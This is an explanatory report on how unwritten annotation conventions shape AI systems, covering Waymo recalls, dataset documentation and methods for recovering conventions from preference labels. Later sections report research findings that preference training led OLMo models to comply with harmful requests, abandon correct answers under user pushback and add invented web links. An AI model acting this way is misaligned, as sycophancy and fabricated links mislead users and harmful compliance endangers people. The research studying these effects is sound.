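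The wrong answer could have come from any of the three sources that Harvey and colleagues distinguish. The worker might have overlooked the lights (error), been unsure which signals count as "active" (ambiguity), or received images that did not show them clearly (impossibility). The question also covers both the vehicle and its signals, so "No" does not reveal which part the worker rejected. The NTSB's account does not describe the worker's instructions or what the worker saw.

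The worker was also asked to describe a scene, but the car used the answer as a reason to drive on. Like the participants in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments, the worker might have answered differently if asked whether the rule required the car to stay stopped. Those experiments don't show which wording would be safer here.

A single wrong answer can't establish an annotation convention. Investigators would need to see how remote workers answered the same question about other buses. If workers regularly said "No" when the stop arm was partly out of view, for example, they would be following a convention. If nearly everyone else answered correctly, the Austin answer would look like an individual mistake.

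The NTSB has not determined the probable cause yet. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistance.

### Other explanations for passing school buses

Another theory is that the cars learned to pass stopped school buses from people. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* suggests that Waymo's attempts to make its cars more assertive led them to adopt dangerous human habits. Human drivers do pass stopped school buses, as five apparently did in the January incident.

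The public evidence does not favour this theory. Waymo attributes the original defect to a designed feature. The car in Austin waited while four vehicles went past, and moved only after a person gave it the wrong answer. Koopman, a safety researcher, estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars committed school bus violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, though Waymo maintains that its cars did better than people. If Koopman is right, imitating ordinary drivers could not account for most of the violations.

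Koopman describes another problem that could involve labels more directly. A stop sign on a school bus, or in the hand of a crossing guard, means something different from a stop sign on a post. A driver who stops at a post may go once the way is clear, but one who stops for a school bus must wait until its signals are off. If labellers marked all of these signs as "stop sign", the training data would lose the distinction. Koopman presents this as a challenge for end-to-end systems and does not claim that it caused the Waymo incidents.

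### Detecting a hazard and responding to it

A convention about labelling objects mainly affects what a car detects. If a car detects a hazard correctly but responds badly, the fault is more likely in its planning, although planning can also be learned from people's judgments. Waymo's recall reports don't always distinguish detection faults from planning faults.

Waymo's recall for chains and gates followed 16 collisions with these and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. The company attributes the collisions to either how the system detected the barriers or how it responded to them. Labellers who left thin chains unmarked could have contributed to a detection failure, but probably not to a failure in the system's response.

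The flooding recall is clearer. In April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not have been able to cross, and it slowed down but kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as a failure to stop in response to detecting the water. As a temporary remedy, the company restricted driving when and where fast roads were more likely to flood. This protected passengers but didn't change whatever had caused the car to keep going.

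Waymo's freeway recall involved both kinds of failure. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times, and Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo says these cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

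A car could detect every cone and still fail to recognise the closed zone, because only the row as a whole shows that a lane is closed. If annotators label single cones but not the area they close, the system could get little training in distinguishing a cone from a closed area. But the company does not say whether its labels cover whole zones, and a planner that ranked the hazards badly could have made the same mistake with perfect labels.

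Waymo filed two versions of its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In the first, dated 17 June, Waymo promises software improvements in general terms. In the second, dated 2 July, it explains that the updated software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one.

The field for the cause is blank in both versions of the report. Waymo had restricted freeway driving in May until it could identify the "root causes", and began lifting the restrictions on 25 June. It had presumably found an explanation by then, but the revised report describes only the remedy. Because the update addressed both recognition and priority, its success would not show which of the two had caused the problem.

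### The Uber crash of 2018

A full accident investigation can uncover more than a recall report. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

The system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

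The assumption about crosswalks was part of the design, and nothing in the finding links it to annotators. The changing categories raise a separate question about labels. Specifications for driving data differ on whether a person and the thing they are riding or pushing count as one object or two, and a system trained on few examples of people walking beside bicycles could have trouble under either convention. Investigators would have needed to examine the training labels as well as the software to find out whether that mattered in Tempe.

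### Records that could link a recall to annotation

NHTSA has the power to demand detailed information, and in December 2025 it sent Waymo 12 requests in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how the system or a remote worker decides whether a car may pass a stopped school bus, how Waymo detects and classifies such buses, and how the company designs changes to the remote assistance interface. It also requested a record of every relevant design change since March 2020 and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The number of encounters would help separate the effect of the August software from that of the school calendar.

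None of the requests mentions labelling instructions or training data by name. The question about classifying school buses might cover them, and NHTSA's definition of the system includes its data. But a company could answer that question by describing how its software works now, without explaining what labellers had to do when a stop arm was half extended or a bus had its hazard lights on.

To show that a convention existed, investigators would need the instructions in force when people labelled the relevant scenes, including any supervisors' answers to labellers' questions. They would also need the labels, preferably with each labeller's answer kept separate. These records might show, for example, that nearly all labellers treated half-extended stop arms as retracted, although the instructions did not cover them.

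The next step would be to connect those labels to the software in the recalled cars. A log of the data used to train each release would show, for example, whether before 20 August Waymo had changed any labels used by its prediction method. If it had not, investigators would have to look at the other changes in that release.

A match in timing would still not be proof. Waymo could replay a recorded encounter with a school bus in simulation, first with the August software and then with the same software using the older prediction method. If the car stayed stopped in the second run, that would support the company's account of the defect. To test whether the labelling had an effect, engineers would have to retrain the new prediction method with the disputed labels corrected and everything else unchanged, then run the simulation again. They would need many encounters and several training runs,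 because one car's behaviour in one scene could change by chance.

For the January incident, the important records are the images the worker saw, the instructions for answering the question, and other workers' answers to the same question. NHTSA's list includes video of any remote assistance in the incidents. Investigators would also need to know whether Waymo reuses workers' answers as training data. If it does, a mistake that sent one car past a bus could later influence many other cars.

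Companies can ask NHTSA to treat their answers as confidential business information and supply a redacted version for the public. NHTSA could therefore trace a recall to an annotation convention that no public document describes.

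## What do dataset documents record and leave out?

NHTSA can demand a company's internal records, but most people who use a dataset have only the documents its creators published with it. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard formats for these documents, and others have checked how much information about annotation published papers contain.

### What the forms ask

The best-known dataset document is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists dozens of questions for a dataset's creators, from who funded the work to who will maintain it. Creators should describe the labels and any labelling they did, and state who collected the data and how much those people earned. None of the questions is about the instructions that annotators received. By contrast, creators who asked people for permission to use their data should reproduce the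 exact wording of the request.

Suppose a team had crowdworkers mark comments as toxic or not. The team could answer the labelling question in "Datasheets for Datasets" in one sentence, without explaining whether swearing among friends counted as toxic. Gebru and colleagues don't intend their list of questions to be complete, and a careful team could attach its labelling guidelines, but nothing in the list prompts it to.

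Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, record more about who the annotators were. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) compares several forms and lists data statements as covering annotation but not annotators' guidelines. Knowing annotators' backgrounds can help a reader guess a convention. For example, if every rater lived in the United States, a preference for replies with a US hotline number would be unsurprising. But background only weakly predicts individual judgments, as the PluriHarms ratings showed.

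*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to covering annotation conventions. One of its questions is "What are the precise instructions that were provided to annotators?" The table matches questions from *CrowdWorkSheets* and from datasheets to the five kinds of undocumented convention.

| Source of the convention | Closest question in a datasheet | Closest question in *CrowdWorkSheets* | What the answers could still leave out |
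|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's habit | Errors and noise in the data | Patterns of disagreement | A habit on items that nobody else labelled |
| A habit that annotators share | None | Assumptions about annotators | A habit that the creators never noticed |
| Spoken instructions | None | The platform's communication channels and their effect on the labels | Anything said in a meeting or phone call |
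| Private written instructions | None | The precise instructions | An annotation firm's own notes |
| Categories or interface | Description of the labels | Choice of wording | Why the team chose those categories or that unit of text |

*CrowdWorkSheets* includes a completed form for an invented project in which a team wants 20,000 tweets labelled for toxicity. The team tests the wording of its instructions in pilot studies, then publishes the final version and each annotator's answers. It also explains that it left the definition of toxicity partly open because it wanted people's own judgments. Readers can therefore tell that annotators had to settle some cases themselves, but not how they settled them.

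The team invites comments at the end of the survey but omits them from the published dataset because most annotators leave the box blank. The few comments it does receive might explain how their writers handled sarcasm or quoted insults.

The imaginary team also tests annotators on tweets that its own researchers considered unambiguously toxic, and rejects those who don't mark them as toxic. If the researchers share a convention about what is obviously toxic, this test selects annotators who share it too. The form at least records the test, so a reader could spot the problem.

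### Filling in the form too late

Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset creators read all the datasheet questions before they collect any data. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a version for machine translation, shows why this timing matters. It was designed for experts documenting datasets that other people had made. It leaves out every question about cleaning and labelling because these experts would most likely not know the answers, though they were invited to add whatever they did know.

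Six of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had struggled to use existing annotated data and guidelines, including some they had helped create. A main reason was that the concepts often lacked a consistent definition. Harvey and colleagues also cite a review of datasets annotated for negation, which found that a third had no guidelines.

### How often papers describe the instructions

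In an early count, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) examined 164 papers, mostly preprints, from a search for work on classifying tweets. Seventy-four of them used new labels obtained from people. Of these, 47.3 per cent gave no information about instructions, and 43.2 per cent reported giving annotators definitions or examples. In the remaining 9.5 per cent, annotators had only the question. Nearly a quarter of the papers did not report who the annotators were.

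Even the 43.2 per cent is a generous estimate of how many papers state their conventions, because a paper could qualify by describing or referring to such instructions without reproducing them. Geiger and colleagues also counted papers whose authors had done the labelling themselves and presented a definition, even if those authors only implied that they had used it.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger assessment of language technology research from 2018 to 2025. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading publication venues for 34 terms such as "crowdworker", then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers.

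Papers usually reported where the annotators came from (90.4 per cent of tasks) and how many items they labelled (86.0 per cent). They released guidelines for only 34.1 per cent of tasks and mentioned annotator training for 18.7 per cent. Only some details became much more common in papers over the period.

| Detail reported | Share of tasks, 2018–2021 | Share of tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
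| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Annotation guidelines released | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Annotator training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| A method of resolving disagreements | 22.6% | 24.4% |
| Filtering of labels after collection | 28.1% | 23.9% |

The row on disagreements matters most for conventions, because a team is most likely to settle an open case explicitly when annotators disagree. Papers reported keeping the full spread of answers as the final label in just 14 of the 2,667 tasks, though some tasks had only one annotator and so had no disagreements to resolve.

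In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, introduced a checklist to prompt authors to consider their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement in reporting. Reporting had been getting more complete since 2018, and it improved more slowly after 2022. They suggest that the checklist may have formalised practices that were already spreading. Papers that used annotators to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used them to build datasets.

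The figure for guidelines is one of the less reliable. When two people checked the same task, they agreed on whether the paper had released adequate guidelines only 66.2 per cent of the time, and Gemini matched their final verdict 71.9 per cent of the time. The researchers also told people to count guidelines only if they were accessible, for example through a working link, but Gemini's prompt accepted links that might be broken. The share of tasks whose guidelines a reader could obtain today may therefore be below 34.1 per cent. The keyword search could also have inflated the figure by favouring papers that emphasise annotation.

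As a minimum for every task, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers report:

- how the researchers recruited annotators, how many there were and how much they were paid
- annotators' training, expertise and command of the language
- the number of items, and of annotators per item
- quality control
- where to find the guidelines.

For subjective topics such as hate speech, the recommended documentation includes relevant facts about annotators' backgrounds. When a model does the annotating, it includes the model's exact version, the prompts and decision rules, the settings, and how researchers validated the labels.

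These recommendations would make many private written rules public. But they don't specifically include a history of the guidelines. Researchers could follow them by releasing the final version, without mentioning that half the labels were made under an earlier one.

### When the rules change midway

Geiger and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. Five people labelled each of the 164 papers, but they disagreed on some points and the team revised its rules along the way. At least two team members then re-examined every paper under the new rules. The share of cases where everyone initially agreed rose from 66.7 to 84.8 per cent.

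Better rules may have increased agreement, but the second group also saw a summary of the first group's labels. Two people are also more likely than five to agree unanimously. If each person independently gives the usual answer 92 per cent of the time, five people will all give it about 66 per cent of the time, and two people about 85 per cent. If most papers had only two checkers in the second round, this alone could explain nearly the whole increase. Readers can consider this possibility only because Geiger and colleagues reported both rounds and published their final instructions.

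Annotators' standards can also shift while the written instructions stay the same. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said that as you label data, "your understanding of the construct will change". Asking annotators to relabel some early items later could reveal such a shift. Researchers seldom report doing this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found 56 examples among more than 80,000 papers in the ACL's archive.

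Informal checks leave even less of a record. Eight of the ten interviewees had looked through a sample of labels to see if they seemed right, but they did not document or publish the results. If a manager adjusts the task after such a check, the published guidelines may include the new rule but not the problem that prompted it. For instance, someone who saw only the final unit of text in the trial-transcript project would not know that the team had considered the drawbacks of enlarging it.

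### Scoring the documents automatically

Conference reviewers have little time to check all this, so Winata and colleagues propose using a model for part of the work. Their system, DataRubrics, covers ten aspects of a dataset, including its annotators, guidelines and quality checks. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, classifies a paper on each aspect, giving reasons and pointing to the relevant passages.

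The researchers also had experts classify 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with a second expert checking each result. When they rechecked 100 of the experts' annotations using GPT-4.1 mini's output, 26 per cent were still wrong. The experts often mistook annotations written by people for the work of a model. GPT-4.1 mini made similar mistakes, so it isn't clearly more accurate than the experts. Because its output guided the recheck, errors it shared with the experts may have gone unnoticed.

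A system like this can detect that a paper lacks guidelines, or that the guidelines contain no examples. It can't check whether annotators followed the guidelines or what else a supervisor told them, because its only input is the paper. Authors who know the criteria could also raise their scores by tidying up the guidelines after labelling, which would make the published version clearer but a less accurate record of what annotators had read.

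### What companies and regulators require

The surveys by Geiger and Kunilovskaya cover published research, which includes little of the preference data behind commercial chatbots. Outsiders still learn about those data mostly from companies' own accounts and from leaks. Even a detailed account, such as OpenAI's explanation of the goblins, can leave out how the data were annotated.

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet could expose a company to legal risk or give away proprietary information. These are stronger reasons to withhold the ratings than to withhold the guidelines. A company could publish its guidelines without the ratings, or show them to an outside auditor in confidence.

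The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates how some developers annotate data. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess people's credit. Providers that train such systems on data must have suitable practices for managing the data, including annotation and labelling. These practices must also cover their assumptions, especially about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. Many annotation conventions are such assumptions. For example, a decision to count only moving pedestrians as "relevant" is an assumption about what the label measures.

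The Act also requires technical documentation that describes labelling procedures where relevant. This documentation is for regulators, so a convention could appear there and remain unknown to the public. Article 10 does not explicitly require providers to keep every version of their instructions or a list of disputed cases.

Article 10 is also limited to high-risk systems. A general chatbot does not automatically count as one, and the article does not apply directly to cars covered by EU vehicle-approval law. The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those built into certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

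### Can people write down their judgment?

Some critics of documentation would say that no form can capture what skilled annotators know, because they use much of it without being able to state it. *CrowdWorkSheets* describes a study that supports this view. Annotators looked at Twitter images for signs of impending violence among young people involved with gangs in Chicago. People with ties to the community gave significantly different labels from graduate students in social work, even though the students had trained for the task.

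Longer instructions may not close such a gap. Geiger and colleagues mention a 72-page, single-spaced manual for marking entities in English text, and annotators can remember only so much. *CrowdWorkSheets* also cites research suggesting that very specific instructions don't improve answers to subjective questions.

A team can record how it decided particular cases without putting the whole skill of labeling into words. Geiger and colleagues had to decide which papers used labels from "human annotation", which they defined as labels people made for the purpose of the classification problem. Some papers had sorted tweets by hashtags such as #ProChoice and #ProLife. Twitter users presumably added those hashtags to express a view, not to train a classifier, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude these papers. The team counted them anyway, though it excluded many other uses of existing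 data. Someone with only the definition could easily get this case wrong, but the recorded example makes the decision clear.

A decision log would collect such cases as they arise. Each entry could contain the item, the possible answers, the team's choice and reason, the date, and whether anyone corrected earlier labels. This adds little work if the team is already discussing the case, as the Blinker annotators did before they voted.

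However, a log contains only the questions that somebody raises. Geiger and colleagues told annotators to leave the field for crowdworkers' pay blank if a paper had not used crowdworkers, but some entered "no". The team discovered this while cleaning the data, after weekly meetings and a second round of labelling. The mix-up was harmless and a short program fixed it, but it shows how long a difference in practice can go unnoticed even in a careful project.

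Developers could measure how much of the original team's judgment a log captures. They would give one group of new annotators only the guidelines and another group the guidelines and the log, then have both label disputed items that the log does not mention. If the second group's labels were much closer to the original team's, the log would have conveyed some of that judgment. Any remaining gap could reflect tacit skill, or habits that the team never thought to discuss.

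## Can a convention be recovered from the labels?

If annotators follow a convention that nobody wrote down, their labels may still reveal it. Someone with thousands of comparisons between chatbot replies can check, for example, how often annotators preferred the longer reply.

Recovering a convention from the labels can mean three things. The easiest is predicting the labels, which a reward model already does without producing a stated rule. Stating the rule in words is harder, and a rule can fit the labels even if no annotator had it in mind. The hardest is showing that changing the rule changes the labels or the model. Researchers can ask annotators to follow a different rule, which tests what produced the labels, or alter the labels and retrain the model, which tests what it learned from them.

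### Two rules that fit the same choices

Suppose an auditor has four comparisons and wants to know what the raters were rewarding.

| Question | Longer reply | Reply with caveats | Raters' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mushroom edible? | A | A | A |
| Should I repay my loan early? | B | B | B |
| Can I take this tablet with wine? | B | B | B |
| Is my landlord allowed to do this? | A | A | A |

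"Prefer longer answers" and "prefer answers with caveats" both fit every choice. This could easily happen in real data, because caveats take up space.

More comparisons of the same kind would not help. Suppose raters choose the longer reply with caveats 80 per cent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, let *a* be the bonus for being longer and *b* the bonus for having caveats. The data fix only their sum:

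a + b = log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

To separate the rules, the auditor needs a comparison between a long reply without caveats and a short reply with them. The difference in scores is then a − b, and the predictions diverge:

| Bonus for length | Bonus for caveats | Original pairs: longer reply wins | New pair: longer reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 80% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 20% |

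A single rater's choice in the new pair is weak evidence. If the rater chooses the longer reply, that favours the length rule over the caveat rule by only 4 to 1. If eight of ten raters independently choose it, the odds are 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1. An even split would suggest that both features matter, or that raters follow different rules.

A reward model trained only on the original pairs could also learn any of these splits, so the chatbot might end up padding its answers or hedging them.

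### Turning choices into written principles

*Constitutional AI* is a training method in which a language model judges replies against a written list of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process, starting with the choices and looking for a list that would reproduce them. Their method has five steps:

1. Show a language model one comparison and the annotator's choice, and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
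2. Group similar principles.
3. Keep one principle at random from each group.
4. Have a language model apply each remaining principle to every comparison, recording whether it favours the chosen reply, the rejected reply or neither.
5. Discard principles that seldom apply or don't help, and rank the others by their correct choices minus their incorrect ones.

The researchers tested the resulting list of principles by giving it to a language model and counting how many of the original choices the model reproduced. They began with small artificial datasets whose rules they knew, such as preferring cats to dogs or rude replies to polite ones. The recovered principles often closely matched these rules.

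They then used AlpacaEval, a collection of comparisons judged by people, and reversed all the labels. GPT-4o's ordinary judgments agreed with the reversed labels 27 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o used a recovered list, agreement on comparisons left out of the analysis rose to 66 per cent. On a larger sample, it rose from 34 to 61 per cent.

These gains are real, but reversing GPT-4o's ordinary judgments would have produced higher scores, about 73 and 66 per cent. The score also depends on the model, since GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same list of principles.

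Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many proposed principles were too specific. One was to favour the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. So Henneking and Beger asked for more general principles and chose the most typical one in each group instead of a random one. In a second version, they also grouped comparisons by how the two responses differed in content, style or sentiment, and asked for principles that explained three similar comparisons at once.

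| Test data | Original method | Better of the two refined versions | Unrelated principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with five known principles | 92.0% | 94.0% | 62.5% |
| Real comparisons with a clear difference in ratings | 71.2% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons | 60.7% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

The synthetic test had only 50 comparisons, so the two-point improvement amounts to one comparison. In the last row, a list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, did only about four points worse than the recovered ones. With 500 test comparisons, that difference may be due to chance.

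It is also hard to measure whether a recovered principle means the same as the real one. Henneking and Beger had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how similar each recovered list of principles was to the real list. The refined method's list scored 5.4 and the original method's 5.0, but the real list scored only 5.8 when compared with itself.

Findeis and colleagues also used their method to look for biases in about 13,000 comparisons from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. A principle favouring "overly lengthy" replies matched about 57 per cent of the choices it applied to in Arena and 58 per cent in PRISM. A principle favouring numbered lists matched 62 to 73 per cent across the three datasets, but applied to fewer comparisons. A principle favouring neutrality over information matched 58 per cent of PRISM choices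 but only 41 per cent of Arena choices, so a preference found in one dataset can be reversed in another.

The researchers acknowledge that several lists may explain the same data equally well, and that they cannot show annotators used any of them. Few annotators would say they prefer excessive length. They may have wanted thorough answers, which tend to be long.

### Features that separate the replies

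Asking a language model to explain individual choices may miss patterns that appear only across many comparisons. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation of text into a small number of features that people can interpret.

The researchers first convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's. The sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, using about four for each comparison. A language model then describes what distinguishes the replies in five pairs where a feature is strong, and the researchers keep the description only if it also fits other pairs. They then estimate how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

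The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of a reply | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
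| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Mixing these datasets, as developers often do, can therefore combine conflicting conventions about refusals. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the traits that feedback encourages, also found that raters in PRISM and MultiPref favoured polite answers, while Arena's users showed almost no preference. All three groups favoured wordier answers.

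The sustainability result shows that a true description of the labels can mislead. About three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. When Movva and colleagues read the comparisons, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The annotators were probably following a rule like "stay on topic", but a reward model trained on their labels could learn to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

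A dataset can reveal annotators' preferences only about ways in which the replies differ. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction about starting conversations, but PRISM's replies came from 21 models and often differed in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's replies came from one model that was asked for four answers with diverse values, so they differed more in content. An annotator with strong views on refusals would have had little chance to express them in Community Alignment.

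The features predicted choices moderately well, scoring 0.672 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model whose reasoning nobody can read scored 0.766. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing. In 60.4 per cent of cases, the explanation matched at least one feature active in that comparison, compared with 33.3 per cent for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. These matches are better evidence than prediction alone that the features reflect annotators' reasons, though people can misdescribe their own reasons.

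Community Alignment also records who made each choice. Annotators as a group strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Without the annotators' identities, that minority's choices would look like noise.

The researchers also reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Arena comparisons in which one reply refused a harmful request and the other complied, then retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and its other scores barely changed. The labels therefore had a large effect on the reward model. The experiment doesn't show why Arena's users had voted against refusals, and they may have been testing what the chatbots would do.

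### Reconstructing instructions from labelled images

Labelled photographs show which objects annotators put in each category, though they don't record a choice between two options. Chang and colleagues used these category assignments to reconstruct labelling instructions after failing to obtain the originals for three well-known image datasets, including COCO.

The method represents each category by up to four pairs of a picture and a phrase. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well pictures and phrases match. An algorithm tries many candidate pairs as search queries and keeps the one that best finds the images annotators labelled with that category. It then adds more pairs as long as they improve the search.

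The researchers tested this on nuImages, a driving dataset whose instructions are public. Searches with the reconstructed pairs averaged 15.4 out of 100 for precision, compared with 8.8 for the words in the original instructions and 3.1 for those words combined with the original pictures. All the scores are low partly because each search returned only 1,000 images, while some categories appear in tens of thousands. The reconstruction also helped clarify vague categories, showing, for example, that most objects labelled "pushable pullable object" were kinds of rubbish bin.

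Nine people then compared the reconstructed pictures with the originals and chose which would guide them better. They chose the reconstructed ones 44 per cent of the time. Both sets appeared beside the original written definition, so this test gives little evidence about whether the method can replace that definition.

The method's main weakness is that it produces no negative examples. Under the nuImages instructions, a truck carrying rocks counts as a truck, not a construction vehicle. A new labeller would not learn this distinction from four pictures of construction vehicles. A rule about what to leave unlabelled, such as vehicles outside the drivable area, would be even harder to recover.

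A good search query also may not be a good instruction. This could be tested directly by having new labellers follow each set of instructions and comparing the labels they produce, but Chang and colleagues considered this too expensive to do at scale.

### Tracing a model's habits to particular comparisons

Researchers can also start with an unwanted behaviour and look for the comparisons that caused it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how a reward model's errors on a set of trusted comparisons would change if one training comparison were given slightly more weight. If the errors would increase, that training comparison is suspect.

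To test the method, they altered 6.56 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's data to favour longer replies in one experiment, and 4.17 per cent to favour flattering or agreeable replies in another. The method detected the altered labels better than several alternatives, including asking GPT-4o. They also simulated a novice rater who adjusted a labelling strategy to match an expert's, using the expert's labels as the trusted set.

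People then checked 100 unaltered comparisons that the method had flagged, and judged 47 to be mislabelled. Anthropic's own researchers had disagreed with its crowdworkers on about 37 per cent of a sample, so that rate is not very striking. The method also requires someone to choose the trusted comparisons. An auditor looking for a preference for length needs examples in which the concise reply is better, and so must already suspect that preference.

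Other researchers have traced behaviours in the chatbot itself. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, OLMo complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused. This happened when the request included an instruction about format or style.

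The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between its old and new responses. They looked for training comparisons in which the chosen and rejected replies differed in a similar way. Many of the closest matches rewarded compliance with an inappropriate request. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 comparisons and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent, and swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78 per cent. Twenty language models had written the replies. Leaving out data from the four most problematic models reduced the behaviour by 84 per cent, so a record of which model wrote each reply was at least as useful as the search.

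*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, predicts what behaviours a model will learn from preference data before it is trained. It uses sparse autoencoder features to identify concepts that separate chosen from rejected replies in Dolci, Ai2's preference dataset for the newer OLMo 3. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that these predictions explained 90 per cent of the variation in what models learned. One cluster of comparisons rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a preference nobody would have thought to test for.

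The researchers also planted habits in the data to check that they could find and remove them. For example, they added mentions of goblins to 5 per cent of the training examples. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its responses, and the interventions largely removed the habit. Training on Dolci also gave models a habit the researchers had not planted, which was adding web links, especially on sensitive topics. The links were almost always invented, and the interventions only partly reduced this habit.

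### When no comparison shows the habit

Preference data can cause a behaviour even when a search fails to find the comparisons responsible. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer after a user objected. The rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent during preference training, although the researchers found no example of this in the comparisons. When only one of the two replies endorsed a user's false belief, that reply was chosen just 10.6 per cent of the time, so anyone summarising the labels would have concluded that they discouraged sycophancy.

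The explanation seems to lie in who wrote the replies. In about half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every chosen reply and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, every rejected reply. The reward that best explains such labels is:

reward = log(probability that the large model writes the reply / probability that the small model writes it)

Training on this reward makes the student more like the large model in every way that the large model differs from the small one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer under pressure. Training on this half of the data alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent, which fell to 0.6 per cent when Blank and colleagues reversed the labels.

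Removing the 60,000 comparisons that Goodfire's method ranked as most responsible did not reduce the behaviour, and 75,000 randomly chosen comparisons were enough to produce it in full, so each comparison apparently contributed a little. The reversal shows that the labels caused the behaviour, even though no readable rule about individual replies would have predicted it. The convention was to prefer whatever the larger model wrote, and an auditor could find it only from a record of which model wrote each reply.

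A behaviour may also have come from somewhere other than the labels. In 2026, Rosser and Lee studied examples that a model learns to imitate, rather than comparisons. They trained a small-scale version of OLMo 3, removed the examples that seemed most responsible for each of seven behaviours, and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusal was the clear exception. Even deleting all the bold formatting from the examples didn't make the model use bold less often. Many of the behaviours also appeared after training on coding problems alone, so the researchers suspect that the model had learned them earlier and the examples only brought them out.

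### Who has the labels?

How much anyone can recover depends on what they have access to.

| Available material | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The comparisons and choices | Predicting choices and proposing rules |
| Which rater made each choice | Separating one person's habit from a shared one |
| The source of each reply | Finding a preference for one model's writing |
| Raters who can judge new comparisons | Separating rules that fit the existing choices equally well |
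| The model before preference training, and the training method | Changing the labels and retraining |

Ai2 publishes most of this for its OLMo models. In an article about Goodfire's work, Ai2 (2026) says the tracing was possible because it had released individual chosen and rejected responses, intermediate versions of the models and the training recipes. But outsiders can't ask the original annotators of a finished dataset to judge new comparisons. They can recruit similar people, who may have different habits.

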